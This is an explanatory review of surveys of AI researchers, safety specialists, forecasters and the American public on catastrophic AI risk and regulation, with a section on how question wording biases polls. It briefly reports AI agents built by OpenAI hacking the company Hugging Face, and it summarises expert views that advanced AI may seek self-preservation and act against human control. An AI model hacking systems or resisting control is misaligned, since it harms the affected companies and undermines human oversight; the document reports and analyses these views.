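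The most useful check is for bias from people who take part because the subject already worries them. AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impact of machines smarter than humans. Only 10.3% said "a great deal", so at most about a tenth work on existential safety. Among those who had thought about it only "a little" or "very little", the median probability given for extinction or a similar outcome was also 5%, so committed campaigners cannot be producing that figure.

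This check rules out one bias in the survey, because people who could barely remember considering the subject gave the same answer as everyone else. But it also means that for many respondents the 5% was probably a guess made on the spot. Respondents who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers, which is mildly reassuring.

Differences in response rates between groups distorted the results slightly in both directions. Women responded at about two thirds of the usual rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of those invited. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were also less likely to respond, and they gave higher probabilities of catastrophe.

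Seniority is harder to dismiss as a source of response bias. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her survey invitation because she does not usually do extra work for strangers, and she suspects that junior people are more likely to reply. An earlier survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), supports her suspicion. It compared respondents with nonrespondents among authors at two leading conferences and found that respondents had less-cited work and were more often academics.

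None of this measures the opinions of nonrespondents. Still, it is hard to see why they would differ from respondents by more than 20 points, so the middle row of the table seems a fair reading. Between a third and two thirds of researchers at these venues would probably have given at least 5%. That is enough to refute the claim that only a fringe does, but not to establish a majority.

### Rating a risk and naming it

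The Centre for Responsible Innovation at University College London (UCL) ran a larger survey that seems to contradict these results. It questioned more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries and included the open question "What worries you most about AI?" In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, the main coder, describes sorting 3,718 answers by hand. Only 3.4% named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Karanam's answer to the title question is "our survey suggests not".

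The AI Impacts and UCL surveys can both be accurate because AI Impacts asked people to rate a risk placed in front of them, while UCL asked for whatever came to mind first. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction in the distant future, and is certain that it is spreading fake videos today, may well name fake videos in the UCL survey. That person would be among both the half of AI Impacts respondents who gave 5% or more and the 97% of UCL respondents who did not name existential risk.

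Karanam's reasoning would also imply, implausibly, that AI researchers are unconcerned about privacy and jobs, since only 4% of respondents named privacy and 7.1% named jobs. In its 2024 round, AI Impacts asked how much concern various developments deserved over the next 30 years, and several of those developments resemble UCL's categories.

| Concern | Named it unprompted (UCL) | Rated it of substantial or extreme concern (AI Impacts) |
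|---|---|---|
| False information | 8.8% | 83% |
| Manipulation of people or public opinion | 1.9% | 77% |
| Inequality | 3.8% | about 70% |
| Powerful AI with the wrong goals | 4.0% | 46% |

The two surveys' categories do not match exactly, and their samples differ. Even so, a far larger share of researchers express each concern when asked to rate it than when they raise concerns unprompted, and the gap is no bigger for powerful AI with the wrong goals than for the other concerns. If prompting inflates concern, it does so for misinformation at least as much as for AI with the wrong goals. In both surveys, more researchers worry about false information than about losing control of AI.

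The result also depends on how UCL drew its categories. The percentages in Karanam's full table add up to about 137%, so some answers must count under more than one heading. "Alignment and control", the worry that AI will not do what people intend, is listed separately from existential risk at 4.0%, and "disempowerment" is listed at 1.0%. Depending on how much these three categories overlap, the share who named a concern close to the one in the AI Impacts question is between 4% and about 8%.

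UCL's survey has a worse nonresponse problem. According to AI Impacts, which has an interest in the comparison, UCL's response rate was 4%, and the team did not report trying to measure nonresponse bias. Without assumptions about the people who did not reply, the share of the whole group who would have named existential risk could be anywhere from 0.1% to 96%. Anyone who rejects the AI Impacts figures for nonresponse bias would therefore have to reject UCL's 3% as well.

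### People who work on AI safety

People whose job is to reduce these risks give much higher estimates. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of that field, surveyed attendees. Among the 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25% and the mean was 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%.

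The question did not mention AI, so respondents could include nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. One wrote that most of their probability came from the knock-on effects of new technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilization. The answers are therefore not estimates of the chance that AI kills everyone, although most of those present presumably had AI in mind.

The main reason for the gap with the AI Impacts figures is that people choose their field partly by their views. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand is unlikely to build a career on preventing it. Suppose, as an invented example, 1,000 of 10,000 researchers think catastrophe is likely. If 20% of them and 1% of the rest go into safety work, the field gains 200 worried people and 90 unworried ones. About 69% of safety specialists then think catastrophe is likely, compared with 10% of all researchers, even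 though no one has learned anything new.

Specialists may also be more worried because they have studied the evidence, and a single survey cannot separate this from self-selection. The same ambiguity affects *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which put a slightly different version of the AI Impacts question to people at an event at Harvard. Their median answer before the event began was around 50%, but they had chosen to attend, so that figure mostly describes who goes to such events.

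After the organizers published the summit results, one researcher objected that they had invited some people who already shared a set of views, promoted some of those views in the reading list, and then presented a poll of the guests as the judgment of the field's leaders. The researcher guessed that the guests represented perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject. An organizer replied that many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading the material, and that its main lesson was how much they disagreed.

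They did differ on a point that matters for claims about what "safety experts" want. 73% said the field should direct more effort to the danger of people using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship. Respondents leaned slightly toward spending less on the risk of AI systems taking over by themselves, and nearly all of that lean came from those who expected human-level AI later than 2032.

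### Why experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) asked 111 AI experts for their P(doom), slang for the probability of catastrophe, and about the beliefs behind it. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, and recruited most of the safety researchers through a fellowship program. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, so the figures for that group are little more than anecdotal.

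Respondents' beliefs tended to fall into two groups. People who saw AI as a controllable tool thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that operators could always turn off a misbehaving system, and that others overstate catastrophic risks. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. This split fits the three questions in Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*, one of which is whether future systems will tend to act against human control.

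Field also found apparent agreement, with about 77% of respondents accepting that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have accepted both statements. The two views are compatible, since a person can think a danger deserves attention but gets too much. A campaigner and an opponent could therefore each quote the survey accurately for opposite purposes.

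The least worried respondents also knew the least about safety research. Among all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things along the way, such as staying switched on. Field infers that explaining such ideas more clearly would help. That may be right, but people who find the danger implausible also have less reason to read about it. The most worried respondents, meanwhile, were somewhat less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts.

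### Forecasts that depend on how fast AI improves

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts and superforecasters. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the ninth wave, from May and June 2026. The panel estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. The median expert's estimate was 2% if AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if by then it matched or surpassed the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

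| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Authors at AI venues, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI, no deadline | 10% |
| Safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, slow progress | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, rapid progress | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |

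The two 10% figures match only by coincidence, because they cover different outcomes. The AI Impacts figure includes AI systems taking permanent control of the world without killing many people, which the LEAP figure leaves out. Only the LEAP figure includes terrorists using AI to make a virus that kills a billion people.

Lowering the severity threshold in a survey question changes risk estimates far more than surveying different experts does. The median LEAP expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, so skilled forecasters do not always give lower estimates. Press reports often fail to distinguish between these thresholds. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites Geoffrey Hinton's 10% estimate for the death of all humans and, soon after, the 10% chance of catastrophic harm within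 five years reported by Saeri and colleagues, whose study also counts large financial losses as catastrophic.

Calculating one overall probability from LEAP also requires the probability of rapid progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier report, *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert expected 23% of panelists to judge in 2030 that the world most resembled the rapid scenario. The report seemed to give this figure as the probability of rapid progress, and was corrected after a critic pointed out the mistake. An expert who was sure progress would be slow, but expected a quarter of colleagues to judge it rapid, would give about the same answer as one who thought rapid progress had a one-in-four chance. Multiplying 23% by the 10% risk would therefore produce a number that no expert had forecast.

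### Who counts as an expert

Each of these studies defines "expert" differently, which partly determines its results. AI Impacts counts people who publish at technical venues. They know how the systems work, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of this kind may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Self-selection can therefore bias results toward worry in surveys of safety specialists and toward hope in surveys of people who build AI. Mitchell objects that AI Impacts leaves out the main conferences on AI ethics, where researchers study the harms AI does to people now.

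Publishing research on AI does not make someone good at predicting its progress. In the 2024 AI Impacts round, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When asked when machines could take over every occupation, they gave 2098, although the two milestones are nearly the same. The estimate for every task had also moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Given this inconsistency, researchers' estimates of the probability of extinction deserve no more confidence than their timelines.

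Jacob Coxon's claim that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone is about staff at the leading companies, who have seen systems that nobody else has. None of the studies here sampled those staff at random. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more skeptical than the company researchers that this automation would lead to explosive growth.

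The nonprofit Palisade Research has published video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* and a Czech news report, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade acknowledges that it approached people through its own contacts and that safety team members are overrepresented. The interviews show that some insiders hold the view Coxon described, but how many do is still unknown.

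Another approach is to choose experts by their forecasting record. LEAP's panelists also forecast nearer events, such as this year's losses from cybercrime and whether the US, UK or EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave even odds of such a restriction by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count because Anthropic had already released them. Over several years, forecasts on questions this precise will show which panelists predict AI policy well. But a good record on cybercrime and regulation is weak evidence of good judgment about human extinction, which has no past cases for forecasters to learn from.

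## Opinion polls on AI risk and regulation

Pollsters ask the public how worried they are about AI and what the government or AI companies should do, but rarely ask them to estimate the probability of catastrophe, as AI Impacts does with researchers. American pollsters asked about people's worries and preferred responses repeatedly in 2026, the year AI agents built by OpenAI hacked the AI company Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic made headlines.

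### More regulation

The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked its panel twice whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. In February and March, 65% said too little, 26% about the right amount and 8% too much. In the second survey, conducted between 16 June and 19 July with 1,320 respondents, 68% said too little. The confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 7, so opinion may not have changed.

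Other pollsters got similar results with different question wording. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Navigator Research, a progressive-aligned polling project, reports that 66% wanted more regulation in October and 12% wanted less. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, describes a Fox News poll from May in which nearly eight in ten registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address the subject.

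Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the highest figure for a specific policy. In its poll of 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% would not. Quinnipiac's question mentioned a drawback, which many pollsters omit. But 77% of the same respondents wanted AI companies to slow down or stop, so for most of them slower development was not a drawback. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story, Quinnipiac released these results a day after President Trump announced that the companies would adopt safety measures voluntarily.

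Majorities in every party group want more regulation. In Annenberg's summer wave, 80% of Democrats, 61% of independents and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little. Navigator's figures for "more regulation" were 74%, 56% and 61%. The polls differ on whether independents or Republicans are more supportive, but Annenberg interviewed only 157 independents, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points. The figures also depend on who counts as an independent. Annenberg first announced that 72% of independents had said "too little" in the spring. Its later tables, which also count people who named no party as independents, give 61% for the same spring survey.

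Most people who use AI a lot also want more regulation. Annenberg found that 63% of heavy users and 71% of non-users thought the government had done too little, and Navigator found that 57% of people who said they love AI wanted more rules for it.

One result looks less solid. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual compendium of data on AI, cites a survey in which 41% of Americans said that federal regulation would not go far enough and 27% that it would go too far. About a third were unsure, against 1% in Annenberg's survey. People may find it easier to judge what the government has already done than to predict what it will do. Still, the gap is hard to explain this way alone, and some of Annenberg's respondents probably picked an answer because they had to give one.

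### Who should do the regulating

The majority who favor regulation disagree over who should carry it out. Navigator let people name up to three bodies they would trust most. Independent experts from outside government and industry came first with 48%, followed by a new federal agency with 33%, while AI companies and an international organization each got 21%. 17% trusted none of the bodies listed. Annenberg asked in the spring whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, and 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and 33% were unsure.

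*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research of 2,140 adults from a probability panel, taken from 24 to 28 September. On AI, 39% trusted neither political party, 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% trusted the Republicans more.

### Fear for human survival

Quinnipiac also asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. The 73% in its headline combines the 38% who were very concerned with the 35% who were somewhat concerned. Like Coxon's "could", "could potentially" means only that the threat is possible.

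Fewer people express concern when the question is worded more bluntly. The Future of Life Institute cites a YouGov poll from March 2025 in which 37% of respondents were concerned that AI could cause the end of the human race. The 18 months between the polls may explain some of the gap, but "the end of the human race" is also harder to agree with than a potential threat to survival.

When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing harm. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, reports that most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried about people using them to harm others. AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts and UCL also worried more about false information than about losing control of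 AI.

### Slowing, pausing and banning

In the AP-NORC survey, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying so. Another 8% said it was developing too slowly. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71% answered "too fast" to a similar question YouGov asked for The Economist in May.

Quinnipiac, interviewing in the same week as AP-NORC, offered four statements about what AI companies should do. It found that 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, 47% wanted them to slow down, 14% to keep the current pace and 5% to speed up, according to an Egyptian news report, elbalad.news' *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. The 77% who wanted companies to slow down or stop is 13 points more than the share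 who told AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast. Sampling error could explain a gap of about 4.5 points, but not 13. Quinnipiac's options for slowing and stopping gave a reason, the need to evaluate safety, while AP-NORC asked only for a judgment about speed.

The word "stop" is also ambiguous. CBS News reports that very few of the people YouGov interviewed thought AI should be stopped completely, but a week after those interviews, Quinnipiac found 30% in favor of stopping. Quinnipiac's 30% had chosen a pause with a condition for ending it, whereas a complete stop would also end the medical uses that many respondents hoped for.

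The Future of Life Institute's poll, released with its 2025 statement, found more support for stopping. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes the survey of 2,000 adults, conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents received short definitions of both kinds of AI. Of those surveyed, 64% wanted superhuman AI to wait, 5% backed the status quo, and about 31% gave neither answer. Campaigners like to compare the first two figures without mentioning the third.

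The 64% also includes people who would lift a ban once scientists were satisfied and people who would never lift it. The institute separates the two groups for expert-level AI, which 40% of Americans would halt until it was proven safe and 17% would ban permanently. Most support for a ban therefore depends on proof of safety, a condition Dean Ball found worryingly vague.

Two differences probably explain most of the gap between the institute's 64% and Quinnipiac's 30%. Quinnipiac offered "slow down" as a separate option, which 47% chose. Its question was also about powerful systems that companies are developing now, whereas a ban on superhuman AI would not take away anything people already use.

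The institute's poll also found 73% support for "slow" and "heavily regulated" development and 64% support for an "immediate pause" on advanced AI. If everyone answered both questions, at least 37% backed both. The two positions are compatible, since a country could pause and then proceed slowly, but the poll does not show which one those people would choose if they had to pick.

The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that has tracked American attitudes to AI since 2021, found in 2023 that 63% of respondents supported a ban on AI smarter than humans and 69% supported a ban on sentient AI. It asked people how much they agreed with each statement, a format prone to acquiescence bias. Still, the 63% figure is close to the Future of Life Institute's and two years older, so support for a ban is not just a product of the 2025 campaign.

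| Policy | Pollster | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Independent safety standards, even if development slows | Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026 | 86% |
| Slow down or stop while safety is in doubt | Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026 | 77% |
| Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026 | 30% |
| Immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe | Future of Life Institute, 2025 | 64% |
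| No superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever | Future of Life Institute, 2025 | 64% |
| Ban on AI smarter than humans | Sentience Institute, 2023 | 63% |
| No expert-level AI, ever | Future of Life Institute, 2025 | 17% |

There is good evidence that Americans agree on safety standards, but anyone who says they agree on a pause has to specify which pause and which alternatives it was compared with.

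### Competition with China

The usual objection to slowing AI development is that China would overtake the United States, and polls are inconsistent on how much Americans care about this. In Quinnipiac's survey, 69% said it was important to stay ahead of China, while 81% put safety before staying ahead in innovation, so at least half agreed with both. Bloomberg's reporter noted that the poll does not show how they would rank the two.

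A Fox News poll made voters choose between careful AI development to manage the risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten preferred careful development and two in ten preferred rapid development. CBS News, however, found that most Americans thought the country must develop AI faster than China. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times) reports that in the AP-NORC survey, slightly fewer than half called competing with China a very or extremely important aim for the government, compared with about eight in ten for keeping AI under human control.

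People can want both safety and a lead over China without contradicting themselves. They may think that the United States is far enough ahead to slow down somewhat and keep its lead, or that China would agree to slow down too. None of these pollsters asked what people would want if slowing down meant losing the lead, which is the choice that opponents of a pause say the country faces.

### What has changed since 2023

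The share of Americans who think AI could endanger humanity has barely moved in more than three years. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported a May 2023 Ipsos poll in which 61% believed AI could threaten civilization. GovTech's *What percentage of Americans think AI is bad for humanity?* reports that in August 2025, 58% feared AI could put the future of humankind at risk and 20% disagreed. In October 2026, about 62% of voters told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could endanger humankind.

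The three figures are not strictly comparable. The 2023 question was about civilization, and the latest figure covers only voters, while the 2025 poll covered all adults. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports that the 2025 poll sampled 4,446 people from a probability panel, with a margin of error of 1.5 points. Voters are on average older and better educated than other adults, which alone could produce a 4-point difference.

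Even so, one might have expected a larger rise after a year of alarming news. Some people had perhaps already made up their minds. The share who agree that AI is a danger also does not rise when a mildly worried person becomes very worried. Quinnipiac could detect such a shift by repeating its question, which measures degrees of concern.

Opinion of AI's effects on everyday life has soured more. In April 2025, 44% told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. By September 2026 it was 53%, though most of the rise came before spring 2026. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* describes a similar turn after two years of improving attitudes, and Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* gives the figures, with nearly four in ten adults now saying AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier.

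Opinion has shifted most clearly on data centers, which people can see and may blame for their electricity bills. Quinnipiac found that opposition to a local data center rose from 65% in March to 72% in September, which fits the jump between Annenberg's two waves. Views of AI's effect on the country hardly changed in the Annenberg surveys, so a campaigner who reports that "opinion is turning against AI" should specify which opinions have changed.

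### How much voters care

The share of people who treat AI as a priority has grown faster than support for more regulation. Navigator asks people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share choosing AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. Support for more regulation rose by only 6 points between December and October. At 21%, AI is level with crime and taxes but well behind health care (41%), jobs and the economy (44%) and inflation (61%).

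Wide public support for AI regulation is weak evidence of how people will vote. A person who wants AI regulated but worries most about grocery prices will vote on grocery prices. Suppose that 66 of 100 voters want more regulation, but only 5 of the 100 would switch candidates over it, and 4 of those 5 favor regulation. The candidate who supports regulation gains 4 votes and loses 1, while the other 62 supporters of regulation vote as they would have anyway.

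Voters also need to see a difference between the candidates, and on AI many do not. Annenberg asked in the spring whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better or worse than Trump. On AI regulation, 24% said "about the same", the largest share for any issue. Democrats and Republicans were still 65 points apart on whether Harris would have done better, but that was the smallest gap of the eight. By the autumn, Bloomberg reported, many candidates in both parties were running against the expansion of AI, which left voters in those races little choice on the issue.

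In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 53% of respondents felt they knew "just some" or "hardly anything" about AI, about the same as a year before. Opinions based on so little knowledge may change quickly once a campaign starts to argue about costs.

The midterm elections of November 2026 supplied some evidence that AI affects how people vote. ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli news report, cites exit polls in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a decisive or central factor in their choice. That is far higher than Navigator's 21%, but the questions differ considerably. People who have to pick five issues must leave others out, while people asked about a single issue can call it central and say the same of inflation. The exit polls also combined AI with data centers, and according to ynet, the campaign for regulation succeeded by talking about jobs,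 children's safety and noisy server farms instead of extinction.

Democrats won four Republican-held districts that the pro-regulation campaign had targeted, but they might have won them even if AI had not been an issue. In a June poll by Ipsos (2026), Democrats led by 35% to 31% in voting for Congress. Trump's approval was 35%, and only 22% approved of his record on the cost of living. A Democratic primary in New York that month was a better test because both candidates' supporters belonged to the same party. Alex Bores, the best-known candidate of the safety camp, lost it, although groups favoring regulation had spent $19 million on the race and their opponents $8 million.

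### Experts and the public

Public and expert opinion are hard to compare when different organizations ask each group differently worded questions. Pew Research Center avoided this in 2024 by asking many of the same questions of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, drawn from authors and presenters at AI conferences. In the results, published in April 2025, 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. For its effect on how people do their jobs, 73% of the experts and 23% of the public were positive.

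On regulation, the two groups were close: 56% of experts and 58% of the public worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. The claim that experts and the public agree about AI therefore holds for their worries about weak regulation, but they differ widely on the benefits they expect.

The public and AI researchers also appear to differ on the pace of AI development. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 34% of researchers were most optimistic about a slower pace. That is about half the share of the public that told AP-NORC in 2026 that AI was moving too fast. Part of the gap may come from the two years between the surveys and from AI Impacts questioning researchers around the world.

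### Outside the United States

Nearly all of these polls cover one country, but the AI Index collects some comparable figures on trust for others. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. In another survey, an average of 54% of people across countries trusted their own government to regulate AI. The share was 81% in Singapore, 76% in Indonesia and 31% in the United States, the lowest of any country surveyed.

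Ipsos has surveyed attitudes to AI annually since 2022, but Stanford HAI notes that the set of countries has changed over time, so the international average can change even if no one's opinion does. A median across countries gives small and large countries equal weight, so it does not measure the opinion of the world's population.

Differences in trust affect what support for regulation means. A Singaporean who wants stricter rules probably expects the government to write them competently. Many Americans who want stricter rules doubt that their government would, which may be why Navigator's respondents preferred independent experts. A campaign that counts both groups as "global support for regulation" combines people who would accept very different laws.

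## Experiments on how questions are worded

Quinnipiac and CBS News got very different results on stopping AI development, but wording may not be the only reason, because the polls also differed in their dates, samples and answer options. A survey experiment can isolate the effect of wording. The pollster splits one sample at random, gives each group a different wording and keeps everything else the same, so any gap between the groups comes from the wording or from chance.

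### "Forbid" and "not allow"

*Forbid Or Allow?*, a column by Frankovic, then director of surveys at CBS News, describes the classic experiment, which Donald Rugg ran in 1941. He asked half of a sample whether the United States should "allow" public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should "forbid" them. In the first half, 75% would not allow the speeches, but only 54% of the second half would forbid them, although the two policies are the same.

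Later experiments often found smaller gaps between the "forbid" and "not allow" wordings. In the 1989 General Social Survey, a long-running American study, 19% said the law should forbid marriages between black and white people, while 32% said it should not allow them. In contrast, 34% would forbid a speech by an admitted communist and 35% would not allow it. Frankovic says double-digit gaps are the exception.

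*The Meanings of 'Yes' and 'No'* reports experiments in which people with similar attitudes translated them into yes or no differently depending on whether the question used "forbid" or "allow". Someone who mildly dislikes a speech may say no to forbidding it, because "forbid" sounds harsh, and also no to allowing it, because "allow" sounds like approval. So neither wording is the correct one, and the gap between their results is a rough measure of how many people lack a firm view.

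Campaigners describe the same restriction on AI as a ban, a prohibition, a pause or a refusal to allow something until it is safe. Anyone who cites a poll as evidence of support for a "ban" should check the wording respondents saw.

### Agreeing with anything

Acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, matters for claims about AI because many of them come from agree-or-disagree questions. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, reviewed decades of experiments and reported that, across ten studies, an average of 52% of people agreed with a statement, while 42% disagreed with its opposite. Across seven studies, 22% agreed with both a statement and its reverse, while 10% disagreed with both. Krosnick estimated the average effect at about 10 percentage points.

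One explanation is that respondents limit their effort. Most people first look for reasons to agree, and a tired or bored respondent may stop before looking for reasons to disagree. Others agree without weighing the statement, because agreeing seems polite.

Suppose that of every 100 people, 48 want a pause in AI development, 40 do not, and 12 will agree with whatever statement they see. A pollster can detect this tendency to agree by giving a random half of the sample the statement "AI development should pause" and the other half its reverse.

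| Statement | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| AI development should pause | 60% | 40% |
| AI development should not pause | 52% | 48% |

A campaigner who asks only whether people agree that development should pause can report that 60% want a pause, while an opponent who asks only whether they agree that it should not can report that 52% are against one. A pollster who has both results can add the two figures, and the 12 points above 100% are people who would agree with either statement. The best estimate of support is about halfway between the 60% who agreed that development should pause and the 48% who disagreed that it should not. This gives 54%, a much narrower majority.

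In a 2023 paper, Seth Hill and Molly Roberts showed some respondents a political rumor and others its opposite. They found that one-sided wording could inflate measured belief in some rumors by more than half. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, repeated the experiment on two online panels in August 2025. For instance, some respondents saw the claim that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump, and others saw that he had not. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, averaged about 12 points on panels supplied by Cint, a large opt-in provider, and about 5 points on a higher-quality panel.

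The Cint sample also showed that people who reported postgraduate degrees were the most likely to agree with statements regardless of content, although decades of research had found the opposite. The pattern did not appear on the better panel, so Cruz and colleagues attribute it to careless and dishonest respondents, some of whom had probably invented their degrees. Limiting the analysis to people who passed every attention check weakened the pattern but did not remove it.

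Testing questions on language models would be cheaper than testing them on people, but the models may not share the human tendency to agree. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models legal and linguistic questions and found that in English they leaned toward "no", even where "no" meant agreement. Much newer models may behave differently, but a pollster who wanted to use models in place of people would first have to show that they respond to wording as people do.

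### Answers made up on the spot

Some respondents have no opinion until the pollster asks for one. The University of Cincinnati's *Vanity Fair* (2019), a news item about the late political scientist George Bishop, describes how he asked people whether to repeal the fictitious Public Affairs Act of 1975. A third gave a firm opinion. In another of Bishop's experiments, reported by HuffPost, 4% gave an opinion on the act when interviewers offered the answer "haven't thought much about this issue", and 24% did when interviewers offered no such option.

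In *Measuring Opinions vs. Non-Opinions*, Best and McDermott extended this research to a real law, the USA Patriot Act, and warned that pollsters can manufacture opinion on subjects the public knows little about. AI policy is probably such a subject, since about half of the people Quinnipiac interviewed in March 2026 said they knew little about AI.

Offering a "don't know" option hides some real opinions along with the invented ones. Krosnick notes that people who want to avoid the effort of thinking can choose it as a safe answer. The share of people with a real opinion therefore probably lies between the results with and without the option.

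The order of questions and answers also matters. Krosnick found that people reading a list of options on a screen tend to favor the early ones, while people who hear the list tend to favor the last ones. Pollsters can cancel this out by randomizing the order of the options. The effect of earlier questions on later answers is harder to remove. *Fictitious issues revisited*, a British study, found that people who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give opinions on invented issues. The link was stronger when researchers asked about political interest first, perhaps because people who had just claimed to be interested felt obliged to have a view.

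Earlier questions can also help people think. Krosnick cites an experiment in which a large effect of answer order disappeared after respondents had answered other questions on the same topic. A survey that opens with several questions about AI's dangers could therefore remind people of concerns they already hold or give them new ones. Randomizing the order of the questions shows how large the effect is, but not which of these is happening.

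### One ban, two headlines

The AI Policy Institute, an American nonprofit that polls on AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Its sample came from Cint's opt-in panels, where Cruz and colleagues had measured 12 points of acquiescence. The institute gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. This probably reduced acquiescence, but the evidence from Cint's panels suggests it would not have eliminated it.

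The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording of every question. Three of the questions each offered two of the same three policies. "No regulation" would leave all responsibility for illegal acts with users. "Regulatory guardrails" would require companies to build safety and security measures into their most advanced models. A ban would make it illegal to build systems more powerful than today's until further research proved them safe.

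| Choice offered | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards or no regulation | Standards 78%, no regulation 8% | 14% |
| Safety standards or a temporary ban | Standards 66%, ban 21% | 13% |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | Ban 63%, no regulation 17% | 19% |

In the bottom row, nearly two thirds of voters supported a ban on more powerful AI, while in the middle row voters rejected a ban by three to one. The institute's two questions describe the ban in almost the same words. A pollster who published only one result could accurately report either that voters want a ban or that they reject it.

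The answers are consistent with one another. If every respondent answered all three questions, at least 44% chose standards over both alternatives. At most 21% can have had the ban as their first choice, and at most 8% no regulation. For many voters, the ban was the second choice. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) interprets the 63% as a rejection of unregulated AI more than a call for prohibition, which seems right.

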